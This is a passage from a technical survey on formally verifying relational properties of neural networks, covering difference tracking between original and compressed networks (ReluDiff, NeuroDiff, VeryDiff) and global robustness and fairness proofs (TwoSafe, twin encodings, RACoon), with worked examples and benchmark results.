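Before the ReLUs, u₁ − u₂ = −0.1p − 0.1q lies in [−1.1, −0.5], and v₁ − v₂ = 0.1p lies in [0.4, 0.6]. Since v₁ and v₂ are always positive, the ReLUs leave v₁ − v₂ unchanged. But u₁ and u₂ can each take either sign, so the ReLUs can change their difference. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, and never grows faster than its input, so the difference between two ReLU outputs lies between 0 and the difference between their inputs. ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₂) therefore lies in [−1.1, 0].

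The output layer also needs the values in N₂, which are [0, 10] for ReLU(u₂) and [5, 11] for ReLU(v₂). Both output weights change by −0.1, so the bounds are

o₁ − o₂ ∈ 0.9·[−1.1, 0] − 1.1·[0.4, 0.6] − 0.1·[0, 10] − 0.1·[5, 11] = [−3.75, −0.94].

Without the last two terms, the result would be [−1.65, −0.44]. This interval is unsound because at p = 6 and q = 1 the networks output 0.01 and 3, and their difference, −2.99, lies outside it.

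Loose bounds on the values also loosen the bounds on the difference. Interval arithmetic gives ReLU(u₂) + ReLU(v₂) a range of [5, 21], but its true range is [8, 17]. Using the true range would tighten the bounds on o₁ − o₂ to [−3.35, −1.24].

### What must match between the networks

The affine rule subtracts one weight matrix from another, so the matrices must have the same shape. ReluDiff requires two networks with the same layers and the same number of neurons in each layer, which the "isomorphic-to" keyword in VNN-LIB 2.0 describes. A pruned network and its original meet this requirement, because removing a weight is the same as setting it to 0, and removing a neuron is the same as setting its incoming weights and bias to 0.

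Teuber and colleagues later relaxed the condition on width by padding the narrower layer with rows of zeros, an idea they took from VeriPrune, a tool for pruned networks. The two networks still need the same number of layers, which rules out comparing a small student network with the deeper teacher it was trained to imitate. One could pad the student with layers that pass their values on unchanged, but the paired weights would then differ greatly and the second term would be large.

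Two networks with equal shapes can still give loose bounds, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping the two hidden neurons of N₂, along with their output weights, leaves its function unchanged. But the analysis would then pair u₁ with v₂, whose difference ranges over [−11.9, 2.3] instead of [−1.1, −0.5]. The result would still be sound but much looser. Difference tracking works for compressed networks because they keep the original's neuron order and most of its weights. It would probably help little with two networks trained from different random starting points.

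### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Paulsen and colleagues introduced difference tracking for pairs of networks in 2020 and called it differential verification. They first tested existing verifiers on the easiest case, two identical networks. DeepPoly could not prove the outputs equal however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, finished in less than a second because every term of the affine rule is zero when the weights are equal.

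ReluDiff keeps linear lower and upper bounds on each difference in terms of the network's inputs. At an unstable ReLU, however, it usually has to replace these expressions with constants, which discards their dependence on the inputs. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, show the cost on a pair of neurons whose difference Δ before the ReLU lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. ReluDiff bounds the difference after the ReLU by the constants −0.4 and 0.4. NeuroDiff uses two sloping bounds:

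0.5Δ − 0.2 ≤ ReLU(n + Δ) − ReLU(n) ≤ 0.5Δ + 0.2.

The upper line passes through (−0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), so it is never below 0 or Δ. The lower line is never above either. The sloping bounds enclose half the volume of the constant ones. They also keep Δ as a term, so it can still cancel against other terms in later layers.

NeuroDiff can also give the difference at an unstable neuron its own variable. If this difference reaches the output along two paths with opposite signs, ordinary bounds count the approximation error once for each path. A variable lets the two contributions partly cancel before the analysis substitutes any bounds. However, a new variable erases earlier ones from its own expression, and every variable enlarges the matrices the tool must multiply. NeuroDiff therefore creates variables only for the earliest unstable neurons, up to a limit that gives layer k a weight of 1/k.

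One example compares a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Analyzing the two networks separately bounds the difference between their outputs to [−21.83, 21.12], and ReluDiff narrows this to [−3.11, 2.56]. Adding sloping bounds narrows it to [−1.97, 1.42], and adding one extra variable narrows it further to [−1.65, 1.18].

Both papers used the same 49 networks. Forty-five belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions, and have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Three more classify handwritten digits, the largest with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and one recognises human activities from smartphone sensors. The papers compared each network with a copy whose weights were cut from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413.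 Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff is up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

### Three linked zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues applied the idea to zonotopes in a tool named VeryDiff. It propagates three zonotopes layer by layer: Z₁ for the values in N₁, Z₂ for those in N₂, and Z_Δ for the difference. All three share a set of noise symbols. Some symbols describe the input, some come from the ReLUs of N₁ or N₂, and the rest cover errors in the difference analysis.

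The three zonotopes together describe the set of pairs (x, y) for which a single assignment of numbers to the symbols makes Z₁ equal to x, Z₂ equal to y and Z_Δ equal to x − y. (The printed definition uses N₁'s input coefficients in the last condition, but the proofs use Z_Δ's own.) In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to two different inputs of one network. They explain that without common symbols, Z_Δ would be no tighter than Z₁ − Z₂.

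For an affine layer, the new difference zonotope is W₁Z_Δ + (W₁ − W₂)Z₂ + (b₁ − b₂), which is the affine rule applied to zonotopes. At a ReLU, each neuron of a pair can be active, inactive or unstable. The nine combinations reduce to five kinds:

- Both inactive: the difference is 0.
- One inactive: the difference is the other neuron's ReLU output, with a minus sign if that neuron belongs to N₂. Z₁ or Z₂ already describes this output.
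- Both active: the difference does not change.
- One active and one unstable: if the unstable neuron belongs to N₁, then ReLU(x) − y = (x − y) + max(0, −x). A fresh symbol covers the error in approximating max(0, −x). The mirror case works the same way.
- Both unstable: a fresh symbol covers the gap between two parallel lines that enclose both 0 and x − y.

For two unstable neurons whose difference Δ ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the lines are

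λ(Δ − l) − max(−l, u) ≤ ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) ≤ λ(Δ − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

If Δ is never positive, the slope λ becomes 0 and the bounds are the constants l and 0.

The soundness proof shows by induction over the layers that, for every input, some assignment of the symbols makes Z₁ and Z₂ equal to the actual values in the two networks and Z_Δ equal to their actual difference. This holds at the start because Z₁ and Z₂ are copies of the input zonotope and Z_Δ is 0. An affine layer preserves it with the same assignment because the affine rule is exact. At a ReLU, the assignment keeps its old values and gains a value for each fresh symbol. A suitable value exists because the actual result lies between the two lines, and moving the fresh symbol from −1 to 1 covers everything between them. So after the last layer, Z_Δ contains every actual output difference.

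In the two-neuron example, p = 5 + ε₁ and q = 3 + 2ε₂. The unstable pair contributes −0.55 + 0.55ε₅, where ε₅ is a fresh symbol of the difference analysis, and ε₄ comes from the ReLU of u₂. The output difference is

o₁ − o₂ = −2.262 − 0.377ε₁ + 0.133ε₂ − 0.083ε₄ + 0.495ε₅,

which ranges over [−3.35, −1.17]. Subtracting the output zonotopes of the two networks also cancels much of the dependence on the input, but the fresh symbols of N₁ and N₂ enter at almost full size.

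| Method | Bounds on o₁ − o₂ | Smallest τ it can prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact output ranges, subtracted | [−15.19, 10.01] | 15.19 |
| Output zonotopes with common input symbols, subtracted | [−4.98, 0.33] | 4.98 |
| Difference tracking with intervals | [−3.75, −0.94] | 3.75 |
| Difference zonotope | [−3.35, −1.17] | 3.35 |
| True range | [−2.99, −1.24] | 2.99 |

### Why agreement on the top class gains nothing

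Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with Z_Δ and with the plain subtraction Z₁ − Z₂, and found that the tighter bounds from Z_Δ helped prove ε-equivalence but not Top-1 equivalence. For ε-equivalence, Z_Δ raised the number of proofs from 23 to 352 on pruned digit classifiers and from 106 to 484 on classifiers that were pruned and then retrained. For Top-1 equivalence, the number fell slightly, from 895 to 885 on the pruned classifiers and from 1,433 to 1,401 on the retrained ones. The extra computation slowed the tool down, so it had time to examine fewer parts of the input region.

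A calculation with margins explains the result. Suppose N₁ selects class k, and let m₁ and m₂ be k's margins over a rival class in N₁ and N₂. If difference tracking proves that m₁ − m₂ ≤ d, then m₂ ≥ m₁ − d. Top-1 equivalence assumes only that m₁ ≥ 0, so this gives m₂ ≥ −d. Unless d ≤ 0, that bound does not rule out N₂ selecting the rival, however small d is.

Teuber and colleagues regard this as a limit of differential verification with any abstract domain. Their argument is strongest when the region contains inputs close to N₁'s decision boundary. If the analysis of N₁ shows that m₁ exceeds d everywhere in the region, the difference bound does prove agreement, but a separate analysis of N₂ would probably succeed too, because its weights are similar to N₁'s.

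### Agreement where the original is confident

The calculation also suggests a remedy, which is to require agreement only where m₁ is well above zero. Classifiers usually turn their scores zⱼ into confidences with the softmax function, which gives class i the confidence e^(zᵢ)/Σⱼe^(zⱼ). Teuber and colleagues call N₂ δ-Top-1 equivalent to N₁ if it selects the same class as N₁ on every input where N₁'s confidence is at least δ. Here δ is a threshold between 0.5 and 1, not a perturbation.

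Softmax is not linear, but a confidence of at least δ implies a simple linear condition. Multiplying out the inequality gives

(1 − δ)e^(zᵢ) ≥ δ·Σ_{j≠i} e^(zⱼ) ≥ δe^(zⱼ) for every rival j,

and taking logarithms gives zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ t, where t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)). At δ = 0.9, for example, t is about 2.2. A proof that no margin falls by more than 2.2 between the networks is then enough. At δ = 0.99 the allowance is about 4.6, and at δ = 0.5 it is 0, which brings back the difficulty of Top-1 equivalence.

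VeryDiff checks the condition by solving one linear program for each ordered pair of classes k and j. Each program maximises j's score minus k's score in N₂ over the possible symbol values. These values must satisfy Z₁ = Z₂ + Z_Δ and make k's score in N₁ at least t higher than every other class's score. If no maximum is positive, the property holds.

For two classes, the linear condition is exact. With more classes, it also admits some inputs below the confidence threshold, because several other classes can each score t below the top class and together still hold a large share of the probability. At δ = 0.9, inputs with confidence as low as 0.69 can satisfy the condition with five classes, and as low as 0.5 with ten. A proof is still valid, but it must cover more inputs than the definition requires, and a reported violation may be a false alarm.

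The guarantee also depends on how confident N₁ is. If N₁ is rarely confident, the property covers few inputs. If N₁ is confidently wrong, the property requires N₂ to make the same mistake. Teuber and colleagues accept this because users already trust N₁.

### What VeryDiff proved, and where it failed

The main comparisons were between VeryDiff and two general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, which received the two networks merged into one. α,β-CROWN was the fastest tool at the field's 2024 competition, and Marabou was the fastest CPU-only tool there. Other comparisons covered the equivalence tools NNEquiv, MILPEquiv and NeuroDiff. The time limit was two minutes per query, or ten for confidence-based properties. NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, so its comparison uses that narrower property. The table shows the strongest competitor in each case and the speed-up on queries that both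 tools solved.

| Networks and property | Queries | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the best rival | Median speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, 5–30% of neurons pruned, τ = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15.4 |
| Digits, 5% of neurons pruned, τ = 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 516.9 |
| ACAS Xu, one output | 338 | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43.1 |
| Digits, one output | 1,089 | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |
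| Particle jets, δ-Top-1 | 1,600 | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) | 324.5 |

The speed-up of 516.9 probably overstates the gain. Teuber and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN spent 80 percent of its time in that test refining neuron bounds. Every tool also ran on a single processor thread, which disadvantages α,β-CROWN because it normally uses graphics processors. The larger number of proofs is better evidence of progress than the speed-ups.

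VeryDiff is weaker at finding counterexamples. On the 701 digit queries, it found only 62, while α,β-CROWN found 110. α,β-CROWN begins with an adversarial attack, which VeryDiff lacks. VeryDiff splits the input region when its first analysis fails, but it does not guarantee that it will eventually reach an answer.

The particle-jet networks reflect a realistic use of compression, since a filter at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has to classify events in real time and smaller networks are useful there. Teuber and colleagues trained four small networks with 16 inputs and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons, then pruned 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and retrained the rest. VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. Many of the pruned networks were clearly worse than the originals. In the smallest architecture, pruning half the neurons reduced accuracy from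 about 75 percent to 37 percent. The 77 proofs cover less than 5 percent of all queries, but close to half of the 173 without a known counterexample.

Difference tracking is most useful at moderate thresholds. For one network with 10 percent of its neurons pruned, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without Z_Δ, the same tool had covered only 19 percent of the input region after 600 seconds. The advantage shrinks as δ approaches 1, where few inputs remain to check and even loose bounds are enough. On three networks, α,β-CROWN matched VeryDiff's threshold, but only at δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which guarantees almost nothing.

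On small networks that classify rice varieties, the median speed-up from Z_Δ exceeded 100 when the weight matrices differed by less than 20 in total absolute value, and it declined with larger differences, as the affine rule predicts. It was smaller with four hidden layers than with two, probably because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Network size also limits VeryDiff. It found a proof or a counterexample for only 794 of 3,200 queries on the retrained digit classifiers, which had up to three layers of 1,024 neurons.

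### Quantised networks and longer chains of versions

The evidence for quantised networks is narrower than for pruned ones. The 16-bit copies in the 2020 experiments are an easy case, because cutting a 32-bit weight to 16 bits normally changes it by less than 0.1 percent, so W₁ − W₂ is tiny. Storing weights as 8-bit or 4-bit integers changes them much more. Integer networks often also round the values between layers, and the affine rule has no term for that rounding. An analysis could add an error interval to each rounded value, but this would widen the difference at every layer.

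Teuber and colleagues left the 16-bit networks out of their tests because there is no principled argument that the proofs from any available equivalence tool still hold under floating-point rounding. For integer networks, they point to QEBVerif, a tool that was built to bound quantisation error and does not apply directly to the pruned and retrained networks they studied.

ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff each compare two networks at a time. A developer who prunes, retrains and then quantises has at least three versions to relate. For ε-equivalence the tolerances add up, so if N₁ and N₂ differ by at most 0.05 and N₂ and N₃ by at most 0.03, then N₁ and N₃ differ by at most 0.08. Top-1 equivalence is transitive, but the confidence-based property is not, because N₂ may agree with N₁ at a confidence below δ, and the guarantee relating N₂ to N₃ then doesn't cover that input. Comparing every version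 directly with N₁ avoids the problem, although the weight differences grow with each round of changes and the proofs become harder.

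## Can a relational property be proved over the whole input space?

A robustness proof for a known image gives no guarantee about the next image the network receives. Global robustness removes the reference image. It is a property of two executions of one network N, whose inputs may lie anywhere in the input domain D as long as they are close to each other. The plain classification version is

Φ: X₁, X₂ ∈ D and ‖X₁ − X₂‖∞ ≤ ε. Ψ: N(X₁) and N(X₂) have the same highest-scoring class.

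The input domain is usually a box, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Global fairness is individual fairness over the whole domain, with small differences sometimes allowed in the non-sensitive features.

### Why the plain version fails

Suppose N puts inputs a and b in different classes, and the straight line from a to b is divided into steps no longer than ε. At least one step must have ends in different classes, and those two points violate the property. This holds for every ε > 0, so on a box, only a classifier that gives every input the same class is globally robust in this sense.

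A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so wherever the predicted class changes, the two highest scores are equal and the softmax confidence is at most ½. A workable definition can therefore allow the class to change where confidence is low.

### A confidence threshold or an output tolerance

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) requires agreement only if the network's confidence in X₁ exceeds a threshold κ, regardless of its confidence in X₂. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues named this the asymmetric version and added a weaker, symmetric one, which requires agreement only if both confidences exceed κ. They reason that somebody who sends every low-confidence prediction to a human reviewer can tolerate mistakes in those predictions.

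The two versions differ for a classifier that takes one number x and outputs the scores x and 0. Its class changes at x = 0, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 only where |x| is above ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Every confident input is therefore more than 1.10 from the class boundary, so the asymmetric version holds for ε up to 1.10. Two confident inputs in different classes are more than 2.20 apart, so the symmetric version holds for ε up to 2.20. At ε = 1.5, the pair 1.1 and −0.4 violates only the asymmetric version, because only 1.1 is classified with confidence above 0.75.

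The other repair requires |N_ℓ(X₁) − N_ℓ(X₂)| ≤ τ for a chosen output ℓ, which limits how far that output can move. This suits networks that produce numbers. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. Every ReLU network on a bounded domain satisfies the condition for some τ, so what matters is how small τ can be.

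A tolerance proof can also serve as a confidence proof. As with δ-Top-1 equivalence, a confidence above κ forces every margin above t = ln(κ/(1 − κ)), so the asymmetric version holds if no margin falls by more than t between inputs ε apart. The symmetric version is violated only if a margin falls from above t to below −t, so it holds if no margin falls by more than 2t. At κ = 0.9, t is about 2.2 and 2t is about 4.4.

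### Twin networks

Early attempts to verify global robustness encoded two copies of the network and linked them only at the inputs and outputs. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) added a variable at every hidden neuron for the difference between the copies. They bounded the difference after each ReLU with two sloping lines, much as NeuroDiff does. They also cut the network into blocks of a few layers and bounded one block at a time.

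The paper's small example has two inputs in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and ε = 0.1. The output can change by at most 0.2. A linear relaxation of the two copies, linked only at the input and output, bounds the change to [−2.85, 1.5]. Adding the extra variables narrows this to [−0.275, 0.275].

Wang and colleagues report results for networks with more than 5,000 neurons in five hours, while exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day. But some τ always exists, so "certifying" a network here means computing a sound value for τ. Whether that value is small enough to be useful depends on the application.

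### Softmax inside a product network

The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues uses self-composition, passing Marabou a product network made of two copies of the original. Marabou is exact for piecewise linear networks, so this method avoids the cross product's loss of precision, but it requires a lot of computation. The obstacle is softmax, which is not piecewise linear.

Let g be the lead of class i over its strongest rival, and n the number of classes. Dividing the softmax formula through by e^(zᵢ) gives a confidence of 1/(1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(zⱼ − zᵢ)). The sum has n − 1 terms, and the largest is e^(−g), so

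1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

With the sigmoid function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), these bounds are S(g − ln(n − 1)) and S(g). (The paper prints a plus sign in the lower bound, but its own error calculation fits the minus.) The gap between them is widest at e^(−g) = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

That is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten.

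The sigmoid is still a curve, so the method replaces it with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it. Marabou has no "if" construct for choosing the right segment, but it supports maximum and minimum. The method takes the maximum of the segments below the sigmoid's midpoint, where the curve bends upwards, and the minimum above it, where the curve bends downwards. If η is the largest error of the segments, the total error is at most b, where b is the gap above plus 2η.

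Marabou then searches for a counterexample, with one query per class i. Each query requires that the two inputs be close, that the approximate confidence for the first input exceed the threshold, and that class i score highest in the first copy but not in the second. If no query has a solution, the approximate network has the property.

To extend the result to the real network at confidence κ, the user runs the check at κ − b. The approximate confidence is never more than b below the real one, so the check covers every input with real confidence above κ. If the check passes, the approximate network gives each such input and its neighbours the same class. The proof must still show that the approximate and real networks predict the same classes.

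The published proof of this last step has a gap. Athavale and colleagues show that the classes match when the approximate confidence exceeds ½, but the classes must also match for the second input, whose confidence may be lower. The gap is easy to close because the lead g is at least 0 for the top class and at most 0 for every other class, so any increasing approximation of the sigmoid preserves the top class.

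### What the 2024 method proved

The experiments used four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on data about people. For the German Credit network, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness at thresholds above 0.75, even for large input distances. A binary search for the lowest workable threshold took 45 seconds.

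The other three networks (income, bar-exam results and reoffending) were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less. The income and bar-exam networks have two classes, so their confidence is above 0.5 everywhere except at an exact tie, and a threshold of 0.5 excludes almost no inputs. The stepping argument shows that a network that passes at that threshold cannot change its answer as its continuous inputs vary, so even if the proof is correct, the network makes little use of those inputs.

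The fairness proof for the German Credit network succeeded at a confidence threshold of 0.5 for both gender and age, taking about 10 seconds each. The network trained on COMPAS, data from a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to assess the risk of reoffending, did much worse. With gender as the sensitive feature, there were counterexamples at every threshold tested. With ethnicity, the proof succeeded only at 0.999 and took almost three hours.

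The COMPAS network has three classes, so its softmax error is about 0.17 and a reported counterexample may be false. Athavale and colleagues therefore ran the real network on the counterexample and found a confidence of 0.969. The network is fair with respect to ethnicity at confidence thresholds above 0.999 and unfair at thresholds below 0.969. Its fairness between those values is undecided. The guarantee therefore covers only people whom the network classifies with very high confidence.

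### Many specifications, one graph

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, reduce a range of global specifications to checking whether one output is non-negative for every input in a box, which ordinary verifiers can already do. They build two small auxiliary networks by hand. The generator maps each point of a box to a tuple of inputs that satisfies Φ, and it can produce every such tuple. The satisfaction network takes the inputs and outputs of all the executions and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when Ψ holds.

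The composed graph runs the generator, then k copies of N, then the satisfaction network. The original property holds if and only if the final output is non-negative on the whole box, which follows directly from the definitions. Some examples:

- Output tolerance: the box contains an input x and a shift of at most ε per coordinate. The generator returns x and the shifted input, clipped to the domain. The satisfaction network returns τ − ‖N(X₁) − N(X₂)‖∞.
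- Lipschitz continuity with constant K: the satisfaction network returns K‖X₁ − X₂‖∞ − ‖N(X₁) − N(X₂)‖∞. This is why it needs the inputs as well as the outputs.
- Robustness with an extra "not robust here" class: two nearby inputs must get the same class unless the network assigns the extra class to at least one of them.
- Fairness for a sensitive feature with A values: the generator makes A copies of a person, one for each value, and all A executions must agree.

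"Or" becomes a maximum and "and" becomes a minimum. ReLU networks can express both exactly, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

The monotonicity example is incorrect as printed. It orders the two inputs in one feature but lets their other features differ freely, so a network could satisfy it only if its output depended on that one feature alone. Requiring both inputs to have the same values for all other features restores the intended meaning. Boetius and Leue call their fairness property overly simple because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the sensitive feature, which is known to be insufficient for fairness in practice.

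Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, though they note that α,β-CROWN already accepts graphs of this kind. The reduction is exact, but it does not tighten the verifier's bounds, and they accept that specialised techniques such as the twin encoding are still needed.

### Two inputs that share most of their symbols

Athavale and colleagues (2026) adapt VeryDiff's three linked zonotopes to global robustness in a tool named TwoSafe. The difficulty is that the difference zonotope can no longer start at 0, because the inputs x and y range over the whole domain and differ by up to ε.

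The obvious encodings fail, as a single coordinate in [0, 1] with ε = 0.1 shows:

- Giving x and y the same noise symbol, with a separate one for the difference, is unsound. The zonotopes for x and y then describe only pairs with x = y.
- Giving them independent symbols and subtracting allows differences from −1 to 1.
- Setting y to x plus a perturbation lets y range over [−0.1, 1.1], which includes inputs outside the domain and so can produce false alarms.

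TwoSafe uses one shared symbol and one private symbol for each execution:

x = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂,

y = 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃,

x − y = 0.05ε₂ − 0.05ε₃.

The shared symbol ε₁ sets an anchor between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input lies within 0.05 of it. The resulting set, which the researchers call a differential halo zonotope, contains exactly the permitted pairs. Any two inputs at most 0.1 apart lie within 0.05 of their midpoint. If the midpoint falls outside the anchor's range, the nearer end of that range, 0.05 or 0.95, is still within 0.05 of both inputs. The researchers checked the general statement in the proof assistant Isabelle.

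The example network computes ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q) for p and q in [0, 1]. The input differences between the two executions, Δp and Δq, each lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. The first neuron's input is never negative, so the neuron contributes Δp + Δq to the output difference. The second neuron's input can have either sign in both executions, and VeryDiff bounds its contribution between the parallel lines 0.5(Δp − Δq) ± 0.1. The total is 1.5Δp + 0.5Δq ± 0.1, so the output changes by at most 0.3, compared with a true maximum of 0.2. Subtracting the two output zonotopes gives a bound of 0.7, and subtracting the exact output ranges gives 2.

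After the last layer, TwoSafe adapts VeryDiff's linear programs to pairs of classes. Each program checks whether class j can lead by t in one execution while class k leads by t in the other. In the asymmetric version, k only has to rank first. If no program has a solution, the property holds.

When this fails, TwoSafe divides the problem by splitting the range of a noise symbol. Splitting ε₁ puts the anchor in [0.05, 0.5] or [0.5, 0.95], so the inputs range over [0, 0.55] or [0.45, 1]. The overlap ensures that every permitted pair falls into at least one half. Cutting the domain at 0.5 and checking each half would be unsound, because it would never compare 0.49 with 0.51. Splitting ε₂ or ε₃ narrows the perturbation instead of the anchor's range.

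### Results against the 2024 method

The researchers compared TwoSafe with the 2024 method, which they extended to cover the symmetric version. Each run was limited to two hours and 32 GB of memory. The networks predict bar-exam results (4 inputs, 7 ReLUs), particle types at CERN (16 inputs, 80 ReLUs), collision-avoidance advice from ACAS Xu (5 inputs, 300 ReLUs) and human activities from sensor data (561 inputs, 500 ReLUs).

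| Network | ε | κ | TwoSafe, asymmetric | 2024 method, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar exam | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | false alarm | proved, 58 s |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | false alarm | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
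| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | timeout | proved, 146 s |
| Activities | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | out of memory | proved, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | out of memory | refuted, 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | out of memory | proved, 11 s |

The false alarms come from the softmax approximation. With five classes, a real confidence above 0.9 means a lead of at least 2.2, and TwoSafe uses that condition directly. The error bound of the 2024 method also lets in leads down to about 1.7. At κ = 0.99 the figures are 4.6 and about 2.0, so the older check has far more inputs to rule out. (The 2026 paper puts the error at up to 0.40 for five classes and says that it grows linearly, but the 2024 formula gives 0.33 and levels off.)

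The symmetric version can be proved at settings where the asymmetric one is inconclusive, which is consistent with its looser tolerance of 2t instead of t. It is not always faster to prove. On the activity network at ε = 0.001, it took about eight times as long as the asymmetric version, even though the asymmetric proof implies the symmetric one.

### How input dimension limits the proofs

Halving every input once divides the input space into 2ⁿ pieces for n inputs. That is 32 pieces for ACAS Xu, 65,536 for the particle network, and a 169-digit number for the activity network. TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits to prove the symmetric property of ACAS Xu at κ = 0.6. That many splits would halve only 17 of the activity network's 561 inputs.

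The activity network could nevertheless be the largest confidence-based case in these experiments because none of its proofs needed a split. Training with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them towards zero, helped. At ε = 0.01 and lower thresholds, where the first pass was not enough, TwoSafe mostly ran out of time or memory. The result therefore shows that one pass can handle 561 inputs, but it does not show that splitting works at that size.

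The ACAS Xu proofs cover only part of the input space, a box with about 1/160,000 of the volume of [−1, 1]⁵. TwoSafe found no input in that box whose confidence reached the threshold, so the guarantees might apply to no inputs. For the other three networks, it did find such inputs, and the boxes span the full normalised range.

Output-tolerance methods have handled larger networks, such as one with 5,000 neurons in work by Wang and colleagues. Fukuda and colleagues tested their method on 817 problems, including some on networks that classify digits, objects and traffic signs. Their definition allows any rectangular input region, so a proof of "global" robustness covers the whole input space only if the chosen region does.

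## What can be done when the first analysis is inconclusive?

A negative bound from a sound analysis may mean that the property is false, or only that the computed region is too loose.

In the two-neuron running example, every negative bound is a false alarm, including the triangle program's −1.564, because no shared perturbation makes the network misclassify both images.

A verifier in this position can add constraints between the executions, choose better relaxations, or split the problem into smaller cases.

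### The price of comparing every pair

RaVeN, the verifier of Banerjee and colleagues, bounds the difference between two executions at every neuron and adds these bounds to a MILP as constraints. But k executions form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 executions form 1,225. For a network with 1,000 ReLUs, that makes more than a million differences to bound.

The input layer doesn't need a separate bound for each pair of executions, because one shared δ replaces all the pairwise equations Xᵢ − Xⱼ = cᵢ − cⱼ. After a ReLU, the difference between two executions generally depends on δ, so each pair needs its own bound. Comparing every execution with a single reference execution would take only k − 1 sets of bounds, but bounding any other pair would then mean adding two intervals, which also adds their widths.

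### Tuning the slopes of several executions together

RACoon, the 2024 verifier by Banerjee and Singh, improves the relaxations without adding pairwise constraints. DeepPoly bounds an unstable ReLU from below by either 0 or its input z, but any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, since αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative. An earlier verifier, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes for one execution at a time by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each slope in the direction that raises the final bound. RACoon adjusts the slopes of several executions together to suit the relational property.

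For n images under a shared perturbation δ, the slopes αᵢ of execution i give a linear lower bound on its margin:

mᵢ(δ) ≥ Lᵢ(αᵢ)·δ + aᵢ(αᵢ).

RACoon also gives each execution a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1. For every δ in the box ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

max mᵢ(δ) ≥ Σ λᵢmᵢ(δ) ≥ Σ λᵢ(Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ) ≥ Σ λᵢaᵢ − ε‖Σ λᵢLᵢ‖₁.

The largest margin is at least as large as any weighted average of the margins, which gives the first inequality. The second replaces each margin with its lower bound. The last holds because each coordinate of δ can lower the sum by at most ε times the absolute value of its coefficient, and ‖·‖₁ adds up those absolute values.

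If the final expression, G, is non-negative, then at least one margin is non-negative under every δ, so no single perturbation causes all n images to be misclassified. This is an instance of weak duality, because every admissible choice of the multipliers λᵢ gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The derivation requires only that the slopes lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so neither has to be optimal.

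Gradient ascent can stop after any number of steps and still give a valid bound, because RACoon clips the slopes back into their range after each step and computes the weights by a formula that keeps them admissible. Stopping early, or at a local optimum, can only make the bound looser. By contrast, a search over δ for the lowest margin could miss the worst perturbation if stopped early and return a value that is too high.

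### Two images worked by hand

Banerjee and Singh give a simple case in which the weights matter. Suppose δ is a single number and the lower bounds on the two margins are δ and −δ. Each bound alone has a minimum of −ε. With weights of ½ and ½, the terms cancel and G = 0, which proves the property.

The running example shows what happens to the slopes. With slope α₁ for ReLU(u₁), slope α₂ for ReLU(v₂) and the usual upper lines for the other two ReLUs,

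m₁ ≥ 2α₁(3 + d − e) − 1 + d/9 − e/18,

m₂ ≥ 2α₂(−8 − 2d + e) − 9 − 0.75d + 0.75e,

where d and e lie between −6 and 6. Taken separately, these bounds have minima of −2 − 18α₁ and −18 − 52α₂. Each image on its own therefore prefers a slope of 0, which gives −2 and −18. If the two images then share one perturbation but keep those slopes, the bound on the larger margin improves from −2 to −54/29 ≈ −1.862.

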